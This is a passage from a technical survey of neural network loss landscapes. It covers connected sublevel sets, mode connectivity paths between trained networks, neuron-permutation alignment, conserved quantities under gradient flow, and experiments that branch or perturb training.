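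*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the condition for leaky ReLU from 2N neurons to N + 1. Each neuron's outputs on the training set form a vector of length N, and N + 1 such vectors are always linearly dependent, so at least one neuron is redundant. Its outgoing weights can shift gradually onto the other neurons without changing the network's outputs. Once they reach zero, its incoming weights can take any values. Repeating this rebuilds the whole layer one neuron at a time.

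The theorem can fail with N neurons. An example is a network with two hidden neurons, two outputs and no output biases, trained on two examples with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hidden neurons' outputs on the two examples form a 2 × 2 matrix F. The network can fit both targets exactly only if F has a nonzero determinant. Swapping the two neurons swaps the columns of F and gives another exact solution, whose determinant has the opposite sign. Any path between these solutions passes through a point where the determinant is zero. The matrix of network outputs has rank at most 1 there, so the loss (half the sum of squared errors) is at least ½. Adding a third hidden neuron removes this barrier.

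Nguyen proves a general version for two-layer networks that have at most N hidden neurons and can fit the data exactly. The theorem requires as many linearly independent target vectors as hidden neurons, so the network must have at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. A classifier with 100 hidden neurons and ten classes doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that its minima are disconnected.

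### Connecting solutions with fewer neurons

A width of N + 1 is impractical for most datasets, but some results replace it with a condition on the function to be learned. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start with a network just wide enough to reach zero loss and assume that its minima are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons. Reordering neurons creates copies of a minimum but does not connect them (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one neuron to each layer connects all the copies.

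*Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2024) gives an example. A "teacher" network adds up the outputs of M ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. A "student" network of the same form, with m neurons, is trained to match it on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. At zero loss, each student neuron's weight vector is either zero or points in the same direction as one of the teacher's. The lengths of the student weight vectors that share a direction add up to 1.

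When the teacher and student each have four neurons, the student has 4! = 24 isolated minima, one for each way of assigning its neurons to the teacher's. With five student neurons, one can be idle. An active neuron can then shrink to zero while the idle one grows in the same direction, and the loss stays at zero throughout. The first neuron is now idle and can replace another in the same way. Three such transfers swap two neurons, so repeated transfers can produce any order. The minima therefore form a single connected set, made up of 240 line segments that meet at 120 points.

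Lin and colleagues also study how simple the paths can be. A straight line between two minima stays at zero loss only if each student neuron has the same direction in both or is idle in at least one. Two random minima of a wide student almost never meet this condition. But if the student has at least 2M − 1 neurons, a zero-loss path of four straight segments can join any two minima.

If the student is wide enough, several random minima probably also have a common centre, a minimum that a straight zero-loss line connects to each of them. The authors call this star-shaped connectivity. For k minima drawn uniformly, the probability is at least

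1 − M(1 − 1/Mᵏ)^(m − kM).

For M = 4, this guarantees a centre for two minima with 99% probability if the student has 101 neurons, and for five minima if it has about 6,150. The width needed to guarantee a common centre grows exponentially with the number of minima, whereas connectedness alone took only one extra neuron.

Another approach assumes a property of the two trained networks rather than anything about the teacher or the number of examples. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) call a network ε-dropout stable if, for every hidden layer, we can remove half the neurons from that layer and every later hidden layer, and rescale the rest, without raising the loss by more than ε. They prove that a path with a loss barrier of at most ε joins any two such networks.

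With one hidden layer, the path first moves the outgoing weights of network A to those of its half-size version. The loss is convex in these weights, so it never exceeds the larger of its two end values. Half the neurons no longer affect the output, so their incoming weights can move to those of the neurons kept in network B's half-size version. Changing the outgoing weights again switches from A's half to B's, and the rest of the path restores the neurons removed from B. The number of segments needed grows in proportion to the network's depth.

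Trained networks may well be dropout-stable. Kuditipudi and colleagues derive dropout stability from a form of robustness to noise that they find in practice. In *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019), Shevchenko and Mondelli argue that training with random batches produces more dropout-stable solutions as width grows, so the barriers between them shrink. Neither result covers all minima, and Kuditipudi and colleagues also describe an overparameterized two-layer network whose optima are not all connected by low-loss paths.

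Global minima can stay connected when the loss includes a penalty on the weights. For two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) cites a proof that the global minima are connected and that there are no bad valleys above some width, which the proof does not specify. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes a similar threshold that Kim and colleagues found in the same year. For two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs and no penalty, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) finds that the global minima form two components at width 2 and one from width 3 onward.

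### Networks that cannot fit all their data

Nguyen's width conditions exclude every network that cannot fit its training set exactly. If a layer turns the N inputs into N linearly independent vectors, the layers above it can produce any outputs, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any outputs could give.

Large language models are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so N is roughly the number of tokens in the training text, and one layer would need more neurons than that. The theorem also assumes fully connected layers, whereas language models use attention, which combines information from different positions in the text.

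This doesn't show that the low-loss regions of language models are disconnected, because the width conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The determinant argument doesn't show it either, since it requires an exact fit. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* leaves open whether greater depth could make the sublevel sets connected if every layer is much narrower than N.

The bounds of Freeman and Bruna and of Baturin apply to networks that cannot fit their data, because they concern the expected loss over a whole distribution, which amounts to infinitely many examples. But they cover only one hidden layer and are weak for high-dimensional inputs. Dropout stability looks more useful here because it applies to deep networks whatever the value of N, and researchers can test it on a given pair of networks. Applying it to a language model would require extending the theorem to attention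 layers and checking how much the loss rises when half the neurons are removed.

### How training can get stuck in a connected region

Gradient descent may fail to find a path of non-increasing loss even when one exists. Suppose every hidden neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has such a negative bias that it outputs zero on all the training examples. The gradient for all the incoming and outgoing weights is then zero. Gradient flow can adjust only the output bias, so the network gives the same output for every training example. Once the output bias reaches its best value, small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss, so the network is stuck at a bad local minimum. This happens from a set of starting points with positive volume.

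If the network has at least 2N hidden neurons, this is still consistent with connected sublevel sets. The outgoing weights of the inactive neurons don't affect the training loss, so they can move to zero. The incoming weights can then move until the neurons become active again, and from there a suitable change in the outgoing weights lowers the loss. The loss is constant along the first part of this path, so the gradient does not point along it.

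More generally, *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) notes that a function can have bad local minima and bad valleys, or either one without the other. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that every non-optimal point has a path to lower loss along which the loss never increases. The flat part of this path may go far from the starting point, so bad local minima are still possible. Narrower networks can have worse minima. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite Safran and Shamir, who found bad local minima in simple two-layer networks. The loss curves upwards in every direction from these minima, so each one sits in its own bad valley.

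A connected region can also be very narrow. In the student with five neurons, the minima form a web of lines in a space of at least 20 dimensions, and moving from one line to another requires passing through a point where a neuron is idle. At a threshold slightly above zero, these lines thicken into tubes that can still be very narrow. In 1,000 dimensions, a passage with a tenth of the radius of the wider parts it connects has a cross-section 10⁹⁹⁹ times smaller than theirs. A noisy optimizer could stay in one of the wider parts for a very long time before finding the passage. Theorems about connectedness do not rule out this kind of obstacle, which is called an entropic barrier.

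### Conserved quantities in ReLU networks

The two-weight network conserves u² − v² under gradient flow, and ReLU networks have a similar quantity for each hidden neuron. If w is the vector of a neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, and v is the vector of its outgoing weights, then

c = ‖w‖² − ‖v‖²

stays constant. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons therefore keeps 1,000 numbers from its initial weights throughout training. Two runs that start with different values of c must end at different points, even if both reach the same low-loss component.

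*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) studies the surface on which all these numbers are fixed. For a network with one hidden layer, several inputs and a single output, this surface can be disconnected. If a neuron has negative c, its outgoing weight satisfies v² = ‖w‖² − c ≥ |c|, so it cannot reach zero and therefore cannot change sign. With k such neurons, the surface has 2ᵏ separate pieces, one for each combination of signs. Pieces that differ only by a reordering of the neurons are equivalent, which leaves k + 1 different cases.

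This can prevent training from succeeding even if every sublevel set is connected. Suppose a network must fit three points, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0, 1 and 0. If the network has at least six hidden neurons, Nguyen's theorem for ReLU guarantees that its sublevel sets are connected, so a path to zero loss exists. But if every neuron starts with a positive outgoing weight and a negative c, all the outgoing weights stay positive under gradient flow. The network then always computes a positively weighted sum of convex functions, which is convex. A convex function cannot be higher at 0 than the average of its values at −1 and 1, so the best possible fit is the constant ⅓, and gradient flow never brings half the sum of squared errors below ⅓.

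With six neurons and standard Gaussian initial weights, the probability of such a start is about 1 in 100,000, and it falls with each extra neuron. Common initialization schemes make negative values of c unusual in wide networks with many inputs. In a typical scheme for ReLU, the squared incoming weights of each neuron add up to about 2, while the squared outgoing weight averages 2/m, or 0.02 for 100 neurons.

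Nurisso and colleagues tested the effect with two hidden neurons and the target −(x₁ + x₂), which requires at least one negative outgoing weight. If both neurons started with positive outgoing weights and negative c, training failed. If one of them had positive c, its outgoing weight changed sign and training succeeded. On a breast cancer dataset, the average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive c increased.

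*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) proves that in deeper networks the surface is connected if every hidden neuron has at least two incoming and two outgoing connections. The main exception in practice is a network with a single output, because each neuron in its last hidden layer has only one outgoing connection. Classifiers with several outputs usually have a connected surface, but under gradient flow each run still stays on its own surface.

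How long this confinement lasts in practice depends on the optimizer. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) found conserved quantities for transformers and residual networks. Under training with random batches, these quantities drift, and the bound on the drift is proportional to the square of the step size. Under gradient flow, weight decay shrinks c exponentially towards zero but never changes its sign, so an outgoing weight that could not change sign without weight decay still cannot do so in finite time.

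Large steps weaken the confinement, as they did in the two-weight network. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) notes that the drift in that network is consistently towards flatter minima. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) shows that conservation laws can also break at the edge of stability in two-layer ReLU networks.

Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, may have no conserved quantities. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified version on two-layer linear networks and attention layers. In their calculations, the linear networks had a conserved quantity only with one input, one hidden unit and one output. This is the two-weight network, where the simplified Adam conserves |u| − |v| instead of u² − v².

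### What connectedness means for volume

If two solutions have the same loss and lie in the same low-loss component, that component is the low-loss region of both. The ratio between their volumes under the distribution of initial weights is therefore 1. Under the uniform measure, the volume may be infinite, in which case the ratio is undefined. In any network that meets Nguyen's conditions, all solutions with equal loss share a component at every threshold, so comparing component volumes cannot distinguish them.

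A claim that one solution has a thousand times the volume of another must then refer to regions smaller than the component. Each region could be the set of points that a straight low-loss line connects to the solution, but these sets can overlap, and a point in both would count twice. The claim could also compare the part of the component where networks do well on new data with the part where they do badly. The volume hypothesis requires this second comparison, but the training loss alone does not determine the boundary between the two parts.

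Attraction basins avoid the problem because we can count how many training runs end in each part of a connected region, though we still have to choose the parts. In narrower networks, where no theorem guarantees a low-loss path between two solutions, the solutions might lie in separate components with different volumes. We have to run experiments to find out whether they do.

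## Searches for low-loss paths between trained networks

In early 2018, two groups independently reported low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss, so both groups searched for paths around it. Their networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across an image, and had far fewer neurons per layer than training images. Nguyen's theorem does not cover networks with either feature, so it did not guarantee that the paths existed.

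### The nudged elastic band

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from molecular physics. The ideal result would be the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. Nobody can compute that path exactly in a space with millions of dimensions, so the method starts with a bad path and improves it:

1. Place a few points, called pivots, at equal distances on the straight line between the two trained networks. Each pivot is a complete set of weights.
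2. Compute the loss gradient at each pivot, remove the part that points along the path, and take a gradient descent step with the rest.
3. Space the pivots evenly again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one or two thousand times.
4. Measure the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring pivots. If it is well above the value interpolated from the two pivots, insert a new pivot there.
5. Run the whole cycle 14 times, reducing the step size along the way.

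The original version joins the pivots with springs. If the springs are weak, the pivots slide down towards the ends, leaving too few to measure the highest part of the path. If they are stiff, they pull the path straight and it cuts corners. Removing the part of the gradient that points along the path stops the sliding, and spacing the pivots evenly makes the springs unnecessary.

The search can still settle on a poor path. But if it has found paths from network A to B and from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of their two maxima. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks for each architecture, connected one to the other nine, and repeatedly tried to replace the worst link. The nine links they kept give an upper bound on the barrier for each of the 45 pairs.

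The networks tested were simple convolutional networks (CNNs), as well as ResNets and DenseNets, which have extra connections that skip layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The loss was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100.

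| Network and dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
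| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 26.3% | 27.7% |

The trained networks differed from one another. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, each network misclassified at most 70% of the images that another misclassified.

Draxler and colleagues concluded that minima are best seen as "points on a single connected manifold of low loss". More precisely, they argued that all points with loss below a certain low threshold form one connected component.

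How well the results support this depends on the threshold. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-100, the paths are low enough to show that the ten networks share a component at a threshold of 0.1, but not low enough to show it at 0.05. Since the measured barriers are upper bounds, a better search might connect the networks at 0.05 too. The least convincing case in the table is ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. The training loss at the highest point on its path is 0.298, a level the network first got below about halfway through training, after 71 of 136 epochs (passes through the training set).

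The paper also reports that barriers shrink as networks get wider and especially deeper. This holds when comparing small CNNs with DenseNets, but not within every family. On both datasets, the highest loss on the path was greater for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-44, even though ResNet-56 had lower loss at the ends.

### Trained curves

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, chose a simple shape for the path and trained its free parameters. One shape was a chain of two straight segments that meet at a point θ. The other was a Bézier curve, a smooth arc that θ pulls to one side:

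φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two trained networks, which stay fixed. Each training step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at φ(t) on a batch of examples, and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve. The nudged elastic band adjusts many pivots separately and can follow a more complicated route.

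A single bend was enough to avoid nearly all of the barrier. The table gives the highest test error on each route.

| Network and dataset | Ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
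| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 99% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Garipov and colleagues also connected two recurrent networks that predict the next word of a text. Perplexity on test data, the exponential of the average loss per word, was about 79 for the two networks. It rose to 616 on the straight line between them but only to 84 on the Bézier curve.

The Wide ResNet chain is an exception. Test error more than doubled somewhere along the chain, even though training loss stayed below 0.04, close to its value at the ends, and the network at every measured point classified all the training images correctly. Networks in the same low-loss component can therefore differ a lot in how well they perform on new data.

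Points on a curve can also compute different functions even if they are equally accurate. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a ResNet-164 curve with those of a network at another point on it. When the second point was at t = 0.4 or beyond, the average was as accurate as that of the two independently trained ends. Averaging could not have improved accuracy if the curve only rescaled the weights without changing the network's output.

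The search can find different low-loss curves between the same two networks. For one pair of VGG-16 networks that were 50 apart, two searches with different random seeds placed the curve's bend at points 29.6 apart. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) extended the procedure from curves to surfaces, which researchers can fit under a constraint they choose. A path found this way therefore depends partly on the search. It is evidence that a low-loss path exists, but its length, shape and typical loss may not be representative of other low-loss paths.

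Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) acknowledge this bias in their own work, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They ran the nudged elastic band method on Wide ResNets and found that the loss along the path was often lower than at its ends. The ends were therefore points where training had stopped rather than minima in the strict sense.

### The straight-line test

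Testing a straight line requires no search, so the result depends only on the two networks and the data. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the barrier between networks θ₁ and θ₂ as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }, with α between 0 and 1.

The bracket interpolates between the losses at the ends, so a loss that changes at a constant rate from one end to the other does not count as a barrier. Frankle and colleagues had earlier subtracted the plain average of the two, which gives the same result when the end losses are equal. Two networks are linearly connected if B is close to zero. This again requires a tolerance, and papers rarely use the same one.

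The formula can also use the error rate instead of the loss. With error rates, Entezari and colleagues found barriers of about 0.9 for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, so the network halfway between two good ones was no better than guessing. Networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons had lower barriers of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

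As the shallow networks got wider, the barrier on the straight line between them first grew, peaked at about the width needed to fit the training data, and then shrank. Adding layers raised it quickly. Depth seems to have the opposite effect on curved paths, where Draxler and colleagues found lower barriers in deeper networks.

In the earlier linear network with two hidden units, loss can rise along the straight line between two minima even when a curved path keeps it at zero. The minima include the circle u = v = (cos t, sin t), so a zero-loss arc joins any two networks on it. If an angle s separates the two networks, their midpoint has loss ½ sin⁴(s/2), which is 0.125 for networks a quarter-turn apart and 0.5 for networks on opposite sides.

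### Reordering the hidden neurons

Some of these barriers may come from the arbitrary order of the neurons, since reordering them moves a network to another point in parameter space without changing its output. Two training runs could learn nearly the same features in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated neurons.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in wide enough networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, training with random batches) belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and d inputs, but only at random initialization. The barrier left after reordering shrinks roughly like h^(−1/(2d+4)), which is extremely slow for images because d is large.

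To test trained networks, they searched for neuron orders that lower the barrier, using simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. This removed the barrier for some networks on MNIST, but not for VGG or ResNet. They therefore added an indirect test using more than 3,000 networks, in which they made randomly shuffled copies of one trained network and compared the barriers between those copies with the barriers between independently trained networks. The two sets of barriers were very similar across widths, depths and datasets.

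This comparison is weaker for deep networks than it looks, because when both barriers are at the level of guessing, they match whether or not a good order exists. Simulated annealing also failed on the shuffled copies of VGG and ResNet, even though undoing the shuffle is known to remove the barrier completely. The search was therefore inadequate, and its failure on independently trained networks is little evidence against the conjecture.

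*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced better search methods. The fastest, weight matching, reorders the neurons in network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. One hidden layer at a time, it scores every pair of neurons, one from each network, by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. Reordering one layer changes the scores in the next, so the method cycles through the layers until the order stops changing. It takes seconds to minutes and uses no training data. A slower method directly reduces the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, and gave somewhat better results.

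Reordering removed the barrier for MNIST networks and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the first such result for independently trained ResNets. It did not remove the barrier for ResNets of standard width. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times as wide as usual. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also could not find a good order early in training.

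A failed search cannot refute the conjecture, because there are too many ways to order the neurons to check them all. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders, so Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for realistic widths. They constructed a counterexample in which no order gives a low-loss straight line, but it uses solutions that training does not normally find. They infer that linear connectivity depends on how networks are trained, not just on their architecture.

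In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu present a theoretical study of two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network. They find a double descent, in which the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width grows.

Very wide networks may not need reordering. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports linear connectivity between wide networks with their neurons in the original order, provided that the output scores are multiplied by a suitable constant before the network turns them into probabilities. The paper explains that each layer of the averaged network outputs a weighted sum of the two original networks' outputs at that layer, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) builds on this idea and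 describes the two networks' computations as running almost independently inside the merged network.

A wide enough network may have room for both networks' features, so a low barrier does not imply that the two learned the same features in a different order. The multiplication is equivalent to enlarging the last layer's weights, so if it is necessary only in the middle of the line, the low-loss path is a curve.

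### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have other symmetries besides the reordering of neurons. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream. With a suitable form of normalization, we can rotate this vector and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the network's output.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of symmetry in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They started with weight matching, then trained the neuron orders and the rotation to reduce the loss near the middle of the line. The networks had six layers and started from different random weights. The table shows the barriers in test loss.

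| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision transformers passed the test completely, but the language models did not. Their barrier of 0.41 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5 at the worst point, which is still much better than the factor of nearly 5 left by reordering alone. We can't tell from models this small whether large language models would behave the same way.

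The two-unit linear network also has both symmetries. The networks at angles 0° and 180° have a barrier of ½ between them. Swapping the hidden units of the second network moves it to 270°, which lowers the barrier to 0.125. Rotating it by 180° instead moves it onto the first network and removes the barrier.

We can rotate a network gradually without changing the loss, so the network and its rotated copy lie in the same low-loss component. We can't reorder neurons gradually in this way, so a low-loss line from A to a reordered copy of B does not show that A and B are connected. That would also require a low-loss path from B to its reordered copy, which exists in some wide networks but not in all. For example, in a family of linear networks studied by Zhao and colleagues, reordering can move a solution from one disconnected piece of the minimum to another.

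The available symmetries depend on the architecture. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of encoding each token's position in a transformer. With the older sinusoidal encoding, we can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key weights. With rotary encoding, which many current language models use, only a small family of matrices works. For a typical attention head of size 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in the matrix from 4,096 to 64. Tran and colleagues found that whether aligned transformers are linearly connected, and how much this varies, depends strongly on the encoding.

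Mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer into several smaller networks called experts, need two rounds of matching. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) first matches the experts, then the neurons within each matched pair of experts. In experiments that replaced the feed-forward part of one transformer layer with experts, it reports consistently low loss on straight lines between fine-tuned models.

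### A third meaning of "basin"

Much of this research uses "basin" for something other than an attraction basin or a low-loss component. Entezari and colleagues say that linearly connected solutions are in the same basin. Ainsworth and colleagues write of an "approximately convex basin". A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Di Carlo and colleagues use two meanings in one sentence, writing that low-loss paths connect "basins of attraction" but that training stays in a "single convex basin".

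A single low-loss component can contain many basins in this third sense. On the circle of minima, at a threshold of 0.005, two networks are linearly connected only if they are less than about 37° apart. If ten networks are spaced evenly around the circle, 36° apart, they all lie in one low-loss component, but each is linearly connected only to its two neighbours.

The ring also shows that linear connectivity does not divide solutions into separate groups, because A can be linearly connected to B, and B to C, without A being linearly connected to C. Each network's star-shaped neighbourhood is the part of the circle that it can reach along low-loss straight lines. The ten neighbourhoods together would cover the circle about twice, so adding up their sizes would double-count parts of it, as described in the previous section.

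The same difficulty affects the claim that all solutions share one convex basin after their neurons are reordered, because each network needs a single order that works with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier experiments support only a weaker claim, in which the right order for a network may depend on which other network it is compared with. However, the paper also finds that loss barriers among three networks shrink as width grows, a first sign that the stronger claim may hold in some conditions.

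### From paths to volumes

A path is one-dimensional, so it has zero volume, and the loss along it doesn't show how wide the surrounding low-loss region is. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues found multi-dimensional low-loss regions that connect many independently trained networks, so the connections are not only isolated paths. But DenseNet-40-12 has about a million weights, and a region with a few dimensions still has zero volume in a million-dimensional space.

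Draxler and colleagues' claim covers all points below a loss threshold, but they tested only networks found by training. Their ten runs per architecture do provide some evidence about attraction volume. If no low-loss component received more than 70% of training runs, ten independent runs would all end in the same one at most 4% of the time. So at a threshold where the paths connect all ten networks, one component probably attracts most runs. The runs give no information about components that training rarely reaches, which could have a larger low-loss volume.

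Reordering the neurons in a layer affects volume comparisons less than the number of possible orders suggests. Standard initialization draws the weights of all neurons in a layer from the same distribution, so every reordered copy of a region has the same volume as the original. If neither of two solutions has interchangeable neurons, both have the same number of copies, and counting the copies multiplies both volumes by the same factor. The ratio of the volumes changes only if one solution has interchangeable neurons, such as several idle ones, and therefore fewer distinct copies.

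Di Carlo and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss rises towards the middle of their paths, which suggests that the region narrows there and could form an entropic barrier. We can test whether the narrowing keeps a noisy optimizer near the ends by starting training runs on the path and watching where they go.

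## Experiments that branch, perturb or constrain training

Two networks joined by a low-loss path lie in the same low-loss component, but training may still settle in one part of that component and never reach the other. Researchers have tested this in several experiments. In some, they copy a partly trained network and train the copies separately. In others, they start training from the middle of a low-loss path and track where it goes.

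### Copies trained with different noise

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random batches and image distortions. They measured how far the error rate rose along the straight line between the two finished networks. They counted a rise below 2 percentage points as no barrier, because searches for curved paths between networks had left rises of about that size.

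With k = 0, the copies start from identical random weights. Even so, the error between them rose to the level of guessing for every network except a small one trained on handwritten digits. Copies that separated later stayed linearly connected:

| Network and dataset | Share of training completed before copies stay connected |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
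| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On training error, which is closer to the training loss that defines a low-loss region, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested. Copies that branch late also have less time to move apart. To check whether this explained their stability, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after branching, and the barriers were the same.

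In terms of q(θ), the probability that noisy training from θ ends in a given set, the result is that no single linearly connected region has a q close to 1 at initialization, but one does after a few percent of training. Frankle and colleagues expected curved low-loss paths to join all their networks, including the copies that separated at k = 0. If they are right, the low-loss component containing these networks had a q close to 1 from the start, and the branching experiment measures how training ends up in one part of that component rather than another.

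*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) applies the same design to language models that share most of a training run and separate for the last part of it. The loss on the straight lines between them was at least 0.0067 below the value interpolated from the ends, so the barrier was slightly negative at every model size tested. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) adds a control in which the branches came from different earlier runs. These branches were not linearly connected, even though they branched at the same epoch and then saw the same data in the same order. Linear connectivity therefore depends on the shared weights at the branching point rather than the shared data afterwards.

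### Changing a single weight

Different batches push the copies apart at every step, so the branching experiment can't measure how sensitive training itself is. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise. They trained a network to step t, copied it, and changed the weights of one copy slightly. Both copies then received the same batches and the same image distortions in the same order, on hardware set to compute deterministically. Without the change, the two runs ended at exactly the same weights.

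They changed the weights either by taking a step along the gradient of an extra batch, a direction that training might plausibly take, or by adding random Gaussian noise in all directions. They scaled both changes relative to the size of the network's initial weights.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% at initialization produced a large barrier in training loss between the original and changed networks at the end of training. Changing a single weight, about one in a million, had the same effect. That change was smaller than the rounding differences ordinary hardware introduces, so even two runs with the same random seed could end up separated by a barrier.

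This sensitivity fades quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same small changes after 0.5% of training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through training, only a change of 10% produced any barrier. Training was more stable with a wider, shallower network or with a more gradual increase in step size at the start, but combining the two did not remove the barriers at initialization. The paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay. According to the main text, larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but an appendix reports the opposite for both.

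The barriers are probably not due to reordered neurons. Weight matching did not lower them, and the networks' internal representations also differed. The matching result is weak evidence by itself because the method often fails at ordinary network widths, but representations can be compared without finding the right neuron order.

With the batches fixed, training is a deterministic map, so every set of final networks has an ordinary basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that training takes into it. The experiment suggests that the basin of attraction of one trained network's star-shaped neighbourhood does not fill even a tiny ball around that network's starting point. At ordinary widths, independent initial weights also rarely lead to linearly connected networks, so each such neighbourhood probably attracts a very small share of all starting points.

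In the two-weight network, small errors triple at each step near the edge of the convergence region. Kwok and colleagues looked for similar exponential growth in ResNet-20 but did not find it in the distance between the runs or in the barrier. The standard linear model of chaos therefore does not describe ResNet-20's sensitivity.

### Perturbing pre-trained networks

Fine-tuning means training a network on a new task after it has learned another. The starting weights are far from random, so we might expect them to determine the final region. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10, changing one copy by between 0.001% and 1% of the initialization scale. For well-trained starting networks, the barrier between the copies was 0.00 in every case.

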